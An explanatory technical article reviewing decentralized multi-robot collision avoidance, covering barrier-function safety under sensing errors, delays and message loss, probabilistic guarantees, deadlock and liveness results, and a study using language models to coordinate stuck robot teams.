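The two robots in the aisle drive at 2 m/s and must start braking when they are 4.5 m apart. If they take 0.1 s to react, they get 0.4 m closer before they start braking, so they must decide to brake at 4.9 m. If their sensors can also overstate the distance by 0.1 m, a reading of 5.0 m may mean a true distance of 4.9 m, so they must decide to brake as soon as they measure 5.0 m. An error of 0.1 m/s in speed adds more distance than this, because two robots driving at 2.1 m/s need another 0.41 m to stop.

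This total covers the case where every error takes its worst value at the same time, so the proof does not depend on how likely the errors are.

### Errors in relative position

*Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Robot Safety under Relative State Estimation* (Artuç, 2024) studies two robots with radio sensors that measure distances but not directions. Each robot carries two sensors and estimates the other's position from four distances. In one example the robots are 1 m apart, exactly the safety distance, but both estimate 2 m. A filter that treats the estimate as exact lets each robot approach at up to 1.5 m/s, although neither should approach at all.

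The correction assumes that the position error is never larger than e and that no robot drives faster than v_max. Writing r̂ for the neighbour's estimated position relative to robot i, the robot must satisfy

r̂·v_i + e·v_max ≤ ½α(‖r̂‖² − (D + e)²).

The safety distance grows from D to D + e, and the term e·v_max allows for an error in the neighbour's direction. Each robot uses its own estimate, and the proof does not require the two estimates to agree.

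With the correction, a robot can no longer always stand still, as it could with exact measurements. For example, if D = 1 m, e = 0.1 m, v_max = 0.5 m/s and α(h) = h, a robot that measures a neighbour closer than about 1.14 m must back away, and a robot squeezed between two such neighbours has no permitted velocity. This conflict comes from the cautious bound rather than from any danger, because a robot that stands still satisfies its half of the true avoidance constraint whatever the measurement error.

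Artuç simulated two robots that swap places with distance errors of up to 0.5 m. They came closer than the safety distance without the correction but not with it. But Artuç took e from earlier simulations of the same scenario, so nothing proves that the error stays below e.

### Between two updates

A real controller checks its barrier condition only at intervals and holds the command constant in between. The condition allows the velocity-controlled robot at the wall to drive at 1 m/s when it is 1 m from its margin. If the robot updates its command every 0.1 s, it soon slows down, but if it updates only every 1.5 s, it ends up half a metre inside its margin, even though it met the condition when it chose its speed.

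For the robots in the aisle, sampling acts like a further delay. The distance can fall below the braking threshold just after a measurement, so measuring every 0.1 s raises the required threshold by another 0.4 m, to 5.4 m.

Proofs for sampled controllers bound how far the state can move between samples and tighten the barrier condition accordingly. In *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), the extra margin grows in proportion to the sampling interval. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) derives less cautious conditions than earlier work. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) covers sampling, disturbances and measurement errors in one condition, and *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends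 the approach to cooperating teams.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the system stays inside a set slightly larger than the safe set if the error from holding the command between updates is small enough. A designer who needs a separation of at least D would therefore set the filter to enforce slightly more than D.

### Data that get older as the team grows

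Observations can be older in larger teams. In *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026) simulated 25 to 100 drones that take turns on one radio channel. At 5 milliseconds per turn, a round of 100 drones takes half a second, so a drone may act on positions that old.

The filter aims to keep drones 0.7 m apart, and two drones collide at 0.3 m, which leaves a margin of 0.4 m. In the runs with 200 ms rounds, the first drones to collide approached each other at 4.0 to 5.1 m/s. At those speeds, drones cross the margin in 78 to 100 ms.

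The simulated drones tolerated slightly more, because their data were on average only half a round old. In 250 runs with rounds of up to 125 ms, no drone collided. With rounds of 250 ms, 7% of the drones collided in teams of 25, 48% in teams of 50 and 95% in teams of 100. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues removed the delay but kept the measurement noise, no drones collided. The high percentages are only rough, because drones in this simulator keep flying after a collision.

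These runs drew a new measurement error every 10 ms. A real receiver keeps the same error until the next message arrives, so a wrong estimate has more time to do harm. When errors lasted for a whole round, 48% of the drones in teams of 100 collided at 125 ms, compared with none when the error changed every 10 ms.

In this test, with teams of 50 drones and rounds of 250 ms, raising the filter's separation from 0.7 m to 0.9 m increased the share of drones that collided from 48% to 72%. The drones had to pass through a gate 2.31 m wide, which left no room for the larger separation, so the filter loosened its constraints more often. Predicting each neighbour's present position from a straight line fitted through its last four reports cut the share from 48% to 3%. But predictions can also be wrong, and a learned predictor caused a few collisions with rounds of 125 ms, where drones without one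 had none.

How much delay is tolerable therefore depends on the closing speed and the margin. *RVC-NMPC* (2025) reports that its fast simulated drones cope with delays of up to 50 ms. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested 150 simulated drones with delays of 1 to 5 seconds. The success rate fell from about 96% to just above 92% in two scenarios, but it dropped noticeably when the drones flew directly at each other.

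### A probability in place of a worst case

A worst-case margin also covers combinations of errors that almost never occur. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2020), in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates*, use a chance constraint instead, which is a condition that must hold with at least a chosen probability σ. For each pair of robots, they require

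Pr(‖p_i − p_j‖ ≥ D) ≥ σ.

They assume that random errors in each measured position and random disturbances to each robot's motion are independent and stay within known limits. Their calculations use uniform distributions, but other bounded distributions also work. A normal distribution has no limits, so they cut it off at a point that depends on its standard deviation, σ.

To give the filter a constraint that a quadratic program can handle, Luo and colleagues replace the measured separation along each axis with a smaller value that the true separation exceeds with probability σ. Suppose the measured separation between two drones along one axis is 2 m, and each position may be wrong by up to 0.2 m. The true separation is then between 1.6 m and 2.4 m. With σ = 0.9, the filter uses 1.78 m. With σ = 1, it uses the worst case, 1.6 m.

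σ is the probability that the barrier condition holds at one moment, and the condition implies safety only for a pair that has been safe until then. The decentralised version splits the constraint between the two robots. The halves add up to the full constraint only if both robots use the same estimates, which two robots with separate sensors would not have.

In the first test, six simulated robots swapped places with σ = 0.9. Two collided when a standard barrier filter treated the noisy measurements as exact, but none collided with the probabilistic filter. Eleven simulated drones, with position errors of up to 0.2 m and a safety distance of 1 m, also flew without a collision. The robots had no collisions in 50 random trials either, though that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 6% per trial.

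### From one step to a whole mission

The probability σ applies to one pair at one time step. Luo and colleagues note that over n steps the guaranteed probability falls to σⁿ if the steps are independent. Their six-robot run lasted more than 2,000 steps, and 0.9²⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁹², so the formula gives practically no guarantee for that run. The robots still stayed apart, partly because the constraint is stricter than σ requires and partly because violating a barrier condition for one step rarely leads to a collision.

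Much smaller risks add up too. Suppose each pair has a one-in-a-million risk of collision at each step. With 100 pairs and 1,000 steps, there are 100,000 opportunities for a collision, and the total risk is at most 10%, whether or not the errors are independent. At 100 updates per second, 1,000 steps take only ten seconds. After 100 seconds, the upper bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative. To keep the risk of the ten-second mission at one in a million, a designer would have to limit each pair's risk to one in 100 billion per step.

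Luo and colleagues give a formula for choosing σ for a whole trajectory, but they consider it too cautious for long runs and limit the risk of collision at each step instead. *Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance with Model Predictive Path Integral* (2025) likewise limits the risk that an agent's next step will lead to a collision with a given neighbour.

Adding up measurement errors can also exaggerate the danger. In the drone simulations of Mikołajczyk and colleagues, a measurement error has a roughly one in 100,000 chance of using up the whole 0.4 m margin. A team of 100 drones takes about 100,000 measurements per second, so such an error occurs about once per second. These errors did no harm because each lasted 10 ms, in which a drone moves at most 8 cm.

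Artuç allows random errors, however large, and uses only their average size. If two robots are at the safety distance, the resulting constraint stops them from moving closer at that moment with a probability of at least 1 − η. Artuç acknowledges that this guarantee does not cover a whole trajectory. The required margin is proportional to 1/η, so it soon becomes impractical as η shrinks. With an error of 0.1 m, a top speed of 0.5 m/s and the other settings from Artuç's simulations, a robot must back away from any neighbour within 1.6 m if η is 0.5, and within 9.1 m if η is 0.01. Artuç set η to 0.5 for a series of 100 simulated runs, in which the robots came closer than the safety distance but never collided.

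### Reconnecting before the error grows too large

Agents that exchange messages can limit their errors by communicating when they need to. *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets agents stay off the network most of the time, which saves energy and makes the network harder to attack.

Their model is linear and known to every agent, and disturbances and sensor noise stay within known limits. Each agent estimates the state of the whole team. It also calculates an upper bound on the combined estimation error of all the agents, scaled so that the barrier condition provably holds as long as the error is at most 1. The agents then follow three rules:

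1. A disconnected agent updates its estimate from its own measurements, and it reconnects when its bound reaches 1.
2. Connected agents exchange their estimates, which reduces the errors.
3. Agents that can reach each other through the network disconnect together once all their bounds are below a lower threshold, which is 0.2 in the test.

The proof has two cases. If at least one agent is disconnected, its bound must still be below 1, and this bound covers every agent's error. If all agents are connected, a separate condition ensures that the combined error shrinks before it can exceed 1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents agents from switching back and forth endlessly in a short time.

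Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of four connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay within 2 m of a reference level. They did so throughout a 5-second run, with each agent disconnected about 80% of the time. This is weak evidence for collision avoidance, because the water levels would return to the reference even without control, whereas two robots on a collision course need to act. The method also relies on the link working whenever an agent requests it. In a team of N, an agent may have to consider up to 2ᴺ combinations of connected and disconnected agents, which is more than a million for a team of 20.

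### Hidden agents and lost messages

A shelf or a wall can hide a neighbour that is well within the sensing radius, which breaks the assumption that an agent detects everyone within R. The proof then has to replace R with the distance at which two robots first see each other. Suppose two robots come into view 1.5 m apart, with D = 0.5 m and braking at 1 m/s². The head-on formula gives a maximum speed of 1 m/s, and the proof holds again if both robots slow to that speed. A speed limit at blind corners has to apply to every robot, because one still travelling at 2 m/s needs 2 m to stop, which is more than the whole gap.

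A sensor may also miss a neighbour in plain view. The filter then has no constraint for that neighbour, which breaks the assumption that its list of neighbours is complete. If the sensor never misses more than three scans in a row, the misses only add delay. At ten scans per second, the robots in the aisle lose up to 1.2 m of separation during that delay, and slower robots would lose less. Without a limit on consecutive misses, the proof fails at any speed above zero, because the robot may never react. Under velocity control, a stationary robot satisfies its half of every constraint, including those for neighbours it has not detected.

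The effect of a lost message depends on what it contained. If it reported a position, the receiver must use older data, and slowing down helps as long as the number of consecutive losses is limited. *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) applies this reasoning to four-legged robots that carry loads together. With a delay of 100 ms and a margin of 10 cm to the nearest obstacle, the robots can walk at no more than 1 m/s, and the paper uses a limit of 0.8 m/s to allow for occasional longer delays. The calculation assumes fixed obstacles and leaves no room for braking. Two robots approaching each other with the same margin would each have to walk at half the speed.

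A lost plan breaks the assumption of instant messages that Vielmetti and colleagues make for R3R. If agent A never receives agent B's new plan, it checks its own next plan against the old one, and the two agents can collide like the vehicles that replanned simultaneously near the crossing. Slowing down does not restore the proof, since slow vehicles can also plan to be in the same place at the same time. The protocol would have to change. For example, B could keep its old plan until A confirms receiving the new one, while A avoids both plans until it knows which one B is following.

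### Evidence from real robots

Many hardware tests avoid these difficulties. Choi and colleagues, for example, used a motion-capture system to imitate local observations. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), however, real vehicles had to operate with late messages. Two controllers trained with simulated delays had no collisions, while a version without communication collided occasionally.

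Outdoor tests with larger teams are rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on robot swarms. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% tested more than three drones outdoors. Phillips, Tran and Bradley's own study included 140 outdoor vehicle flights, among them six flights by a swarm of eight.

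Every half second, each drone calculates a box meant to contain all the positions it could reach in the next 4 seconds. The calculation starts from the drone's GPS position and velocity, with an allowance of 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s for errors. The drone broadcasts this box, and if another drone's box overlaps with it, that drone brakes and hovers. In tests, the researchers ordered all the drones to fly to the same point, and the drones braked in time to avoid every collision. However, six swarm flights without a collision are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% per flight.

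The radio link was the weakest part. A box took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average to reach another drone, and in the second phase of the tests the longest delay was 2.8 seconds. Two drones flying at each other at their top speed of 10 m/s would get 55 m closer in that time. The boxes are also predicted from a drone's current velocity, so a drone that accelerates hard after a broadcast can leave its box before the next one arrives.

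Each drone also received only about 60% of the boxes it should have. A drone that receives no box has nothing to compare, so it flies on, and Phillips and colleagues class its safety as uncertain at best. To guarantee safety, a drone would have to brake whenever a neighbour's last box expires. If losses were independent, all eight boxes a neighbour sends over 4 seconds would be lost about 1 time in 1,500. A swarm of eight has 56 one-way links, so a drone somewhere in the swarm would have to brake for this reason about every 23 seconds.

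## Does local safety stop agents from reaching their goals?

A drone that brakes whenever it misses a message stays safe but makes slow progress. Barrier constraints, buffered cells and shields only rule out movements, so a separate proof is needed to show that agents reach their goals, which is a liveness property. In R3R's largest scenario, 3% of the vehicles never reached their goals, and the share of agents that reached their goals under GCBF+ fell as crowds grew.

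### Two robots face to face

Suppose two velocity-controlled robots meet head-on in an open hall, each with a distant goal beyond the other. Both want to drive at 0.5 m/s, the safety distance is 1 m, and they use the half split with α(h) = h. When their centres are d metres apart, each may approach at no more than (d² − 1)/(4d) m/s. At 2 m the limit is 0.375 m/s, and from then on the distance after t seconds is

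d(t) = √(1 + 3e^(−t)).

After 5 seconds the robots are 1.01 m apart and creeping forward at 5 mm/s. They never collide, and they never pass.

The filter returns the permitted velocity closest to each robot's nominal command. That command points straight at the other robot, and the correction lies along the same line, so the filtered velocity has no sideways component, even though both robots could drive sideways at any speed.

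*The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) proves that two robots deadlock whenever they and their goals all lie on one line and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. Making one robot's controller more aggressive does not prevent the deadlock and only changes which robot's constraint takes effect first.

In open space, a slight misalignment is enough to end this standstill. If the line between the robots is tilted by an angle θ from their direction of travel, they slide around each other and the tilt grows at (2v/D) sin θ, where v is the speed each robot wants. In the example, a tilt of one degree puts them side by side in about 5 seconds. Grover and colleagues found the exact alignment hard to produce with real robots because of sensor noise, so they started their two-robot experiment from an assumed deadlock. In the narrow aisle, noise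 would not free the robots because they have no room to slide past each other.

Three real robots jammed in the laboratory. In the case the paper analyses, the robots start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and head for goals on the opposite side. They stop exactly D apart, all facing the middle. Each robot then has two neighbours, in directions 60 degrees apart, and is not allowed to move closer to either. If its goal lies anywhere in the wedge between them, the permitted velocity closest to its desired velocity is zero, so an error of a few degrees does not break the deadlock.

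Larger groups can jam in rings and chains. Grover and colleagues show that N robots can jam in at least (N + 1)(N − 1)!/2 arrangements, counting which robot stands where. That is 15 for four robots and almost two million for ten.

### A jam longer than any robot's view

If twelve robots in a circular aisle all want to drive clockwise, and each is exactly the safety distance D behind the one ahead, the half split holds them in place because it lets each robot approach the one ahead only when the gap is larger than D. Yet they could all set off at the same speed without changing any gap.

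A robot that sees only the robots directly ahead and behind cannot tell whether it is in this ring, where each robot waits for the one ahead, or in an ordinary queue whose front robot is about to leave. Waiting will clear the queue but not the ring, and the robot could learn which one it is in only if information travelled all the way round. Grover and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Duhaut and colleagues that robots cannot avoid deadlock without sharing information about the global situation.

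A local repair can also just move the jam. In a corridor with two lanes, an eastbound robot might change lanes to let a westbound one pass. If another westbound robot, still out of sight, is coming along the new lane, the eastbound robot gets stuck facing that one instead.

### Five policies in the same hundred runs

*Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (2020) measured how much information matters. It simulated five double integrators in a circular enclosure, with 100 random sets of starts and goals, under five policies:

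- **Central:** one quadratic program uses every agent's nominal command, which requires communication.
- **Follower:** each agent takes full responsibility for avoiding the others, and assumes that they do not accelerate.
- **Reciprocal:** each agent takes half the responsibility.
- **Complete constraint set (CCS2):** each agent computes controls for the whole team, with zeros for the nominal commands it doesn't know, and applies only its own.
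- **Predictor-corrector (PCCA):** each agent also computes everyone's controls, then corrects for the difference between what it predicted and what the others did.

| Policy | Mean time | Longest time | Gridlocks | Lowest barrier value | Gridlocks with added margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 13.0 s | 22.2 s | 0 | −0.002 | 0 |
| Follower | 17.4 s | 67.2 s | 3 | −2.84 | 11 |
| Reciprocal | 17.3 s | 84.8 s | 4 | −1.53 | 5 |
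| CCS2 | 14.6 s | 31.3 s | 4 | −1.35 | 5 |
| PCCA | 12.8 s | 23.8 s | 0 | −0.015 | 0 |

A negative barrier value means that two agents came too close. The times leave out gridlocked runs, so they flatter the policies that gridlocked.

The last column shows the trade-off between safety and progress. Enlarging the agents' safety margins removed the violations in all but one CCS2 run, but the follower policy then gridlocked 11 times instead of 3, and the reciprocal policy's mean time rose from 17.3 to 19.9 seconds.

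PCCA almost matched the central controller on both counts without messages between agents, so better information can improve both safety and travel time. But PCCA needs the other agents' accelerations, and each agent included all four others in its calculation, so the test does not show what agents with short-range sensors could achieve. The paper has no general safety proof for PCCA with more than two agents, and 100 runs are too few to rule out occasional gridlock.

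The follower filter also failed to find a solution at some point in 27 of the runs, and the reciprocal filter in 32. A separate example in the paper shows the gap in the emergency braking rule of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt. A stationary robot between two passing ones has no solution, so it brakes, which has no effect because it is already stopped. The other two still have solutions, so they keep driving and collide with it.

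### From which starts is arrival certain?

A navigation function combines the goal and the obstacles in one landscape, and the agent always moves downhill. Dimarogonas and Kyriakopoulos give agent i the function

φ_i = (ρ_i + f_i) / ((ρ_i + f_i)^k + G_i)^(1/k),

where ρ_i is its squared distance from the goal, k is a positive constant, and G_i measures clearance and falls to zero at a collision. The function is 1 at a collision and 0 at the goal. The term f_i is positive only when a collision threatens. Without it, an agent already at its goal would be at the bottom of its landscape and would never move aside.

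No smooth landscape of this kind leads an agent to its goal from every start. Koditschek and Rimon, who introduced navigation functions, showed that such a landscape must have at least as many saddles as obstacles. A saddle is a level point like a mountain pass, and an agent that approaches it along exactly the wrong line stops there. At best, agents can reach their goals from all starts except a set of measure zero, which a random start has no chance of hitting. Dimarogonas and Kyriakopoulos prove this result for their whole team, provided that k and another constant are large enough.

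The proof assumes a circular workspace. Each agent needs to know the team's size and a threshold in f_i that depends on every agent's destination. The clearance G_i has a factor for every possible group of other agents. That makes 63 factors for a team of seven, the largest simulated, and more than two billion for a team of 32.

In *Totally distributed motion control of sphere world multi-agent systems*, Dimarogonas, Kyriakopoulos and Theodorakatos remove the need to know the team's size by counting only agents within sensing range. They simulated 32 agents, but the change weakened the convergence proof. The potential function that steers each agent now jumps when a neighbour enters or leaves its range, so the theorem shows only that either all agents arrive or some pair stays exactly one sensing radius apart. An agent could repeatedly detect a neighbour, be pushed away, lose sight of it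 and turn back. They consider this very rare, but they guarantee arrival only if the lists of neighbours eventually stop changing.

Berkane and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Reciprocal Safety Velocity Cones for Decentralized Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Systems*, need even less information. Each agent measures only the directions of nearby agents and excludes every velocity that would bring it closer to one of them, then picks the remaining velocity nearest to its nominal command. They prove four things for single integrators:

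1. Agents that start apart never collide.
2. No agent's distance from its goal ever increases.
3. If all agents start close enough to their goals, they arrive.
4. From any other start, they approach either their goals or a deadlock.

Because of the second property, this controller never lets a robot back up. Two robots in the narrow aisle therefore can't swap ends, since one would have to reverse into a side bay.

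Berkane and Dimarogonas simulated 1,000 random starts for each team size and called the number of deadlocks marginal. The curves they fitted to the results imply that about 14% of agents deadlocked in teams of 20 and 16% in teams of 36. In one run with 36 agents, 15 got stuck.

### Newer convergence claims

Later work often assumes that agents reach their goals. In *Distributed safety-critical control of nonlinear multi-agent systems*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove safety for second-order agents with limited sensing, but promise performance beyond safety only "if corner cases do not occur", because agents can get stuck near obstacles. According to *Distributed Non-Uniform Scaling Control of Multi-Agent Formation via Matrix-Valued Constraints* (2025), adding collision avoidance to formation control often weakens convergence guarantees or requires denser sensing.

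*Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026) assumes convergence, which it acknowledges it could not prove. It argues that repulsion limited to a region away from the desired formation should matter only for a measure-zero set of unstable states. The three jammed robots give reason to doubt this, because under a barrier filter they stay stuck after small disturbances.

Two papers from 2025 make stronger claims. *On the Stabilization of Rigid Formations on Regular Curves* (2025) gradually turns off an agent's collision avoidance as it nears its target, and says this prevents agents from coming to rest in the wrong place. But robots that meet head-on stop far from their targets, where avoidance is still active. Turning it off also weakens safety, because an agent at its target then relies on others to avoid it. *Learning-based decentralized control with collision avoidance for multi-agent systems*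 (2025) states a theorem that its control law brings every agent to its destination without collisions. If such a law is smooth, Koditschek and Rimon's result implies that it must fail from some starting positions.

### Getting out of a jam

A barrier filter's safety proof holds for any nominal command, so a remedy that changes only that command preserves the proof as long as the filter still finds a solution. A remedy that bypasses the filter needs its own proof.

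The robots must detect a deadlock before they can resolve it. Grover and colleagues declare a deadlock when a robot's filtered command is close to zero but its goal is still far away. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) uses an indicator that lets each agent switch its deadlock resolution on and off.

If the robots are ranked by priority, the lower-ranked one could back out of the aisle. Both stay safe if they keep running their filters, but not if the higher-ranked robot stops avoiding the other, because the lower-ranked robot then needs the longer distances for an uncooperative neighbour. The ranking must not contain a cycle, and giving each robot a fixed number ensures this. Even then, the robots may not reach their goals, because a third robot may block the retreat.

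Robots whose paths cross at a doorway can decide which goes first by adjusting their speeds. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) calculates how much one of two equally fast robots must speed up to clear the crossing first. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) sets this factor at 2 or more and guarantees that any two robots at suitable speeds can keep moving forward. For robots with momentum, halving one robot's speed is safer than doubling the other's, because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. Neither change helps robots that meet head-on.

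If both robots turn their nominal commands slightly to their own right, they slide past each other, and the filters keep them safe. In the three-robot triangle, a robot heading for the middle has to turn by more than 30 degrees before its command leaves the wedge. The 2020 comparison left out such rules because they require the agents to agree on a passing direction in advance or communicate.

Grover and colleagues instead replace the filter during a deadlock. Their robots circle each other at exactly the safety distance until they have swapped places, then drive to their goals. They prove that, for two robots, the deadlock does not return and both robots arrive. They call the extension to three robots trivial, and demonstrate it in simulation and on real robots. The proof leaves no margin for tracking errors and does not consider other robots nearby. The formula for the circling motion also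 uses both robots' goals, but a robot cannot observe its neighbour's goal.

A small random push frees two deadlocked robots in open space. Grover and colleagues reject this remedy because the controller that caused the deadlock may cause it again, and because a push can violate safety. The safety objection applies only if the push is added after the safety filter. At a doorway, two robots could each toss a coin to decide whether to go or back off. They choose differently half the time, so the chance that they are still tied after ten independent rounds is about one in a thousand. This wouldn't work in the full ring of twelve, where no robot has room to back off.

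*Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, or a model that also reads images, to coordinate robots when they get stuck. The robots must stay within communication range of each other, so one robot stuck behind an obstacle can stop the whole team. When the team's average speed falls too low, the model receives the whole team's positions and goals, and all the obstacles seen so far. It picks a leader and a few waypoints, and the other robots follow the leader for 100 time steps. In larger teams, a fixed rule picks the leaders and the model supplies only the waypoints.

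The researchers tested this in 20 rooms with 5 robots, 20 mazes with 25 robots and 11 mazes with 50 robots. Without a coordinator, no robot reached its goal, because the researchers chose environments in which the low-level controller always jams. When leaders and waypoints were chosen at random, fewer than half the robots arrived. In the large mazes, most of the foundation models brought more robots to their goals than A*, a standard path-search algorithm, did. Models that read text did better than those that read images, but their prompts grew with the number of obstacles. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

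The coordinator cannot override the low-level controller, so a bad waypoint should delay the team rather than cause a collision. Garg and colleagues call that controller provably safe, but it is a modified GCBF+ policy with an unverified certificate. They also argue that the team cannot deadlock, because at least one robot always has free space to move when the coordinator steps in. That argument rules out only a complete standstill. The team could still keep following its waypoints out of a dead end and driving back in, and never reach its goals.
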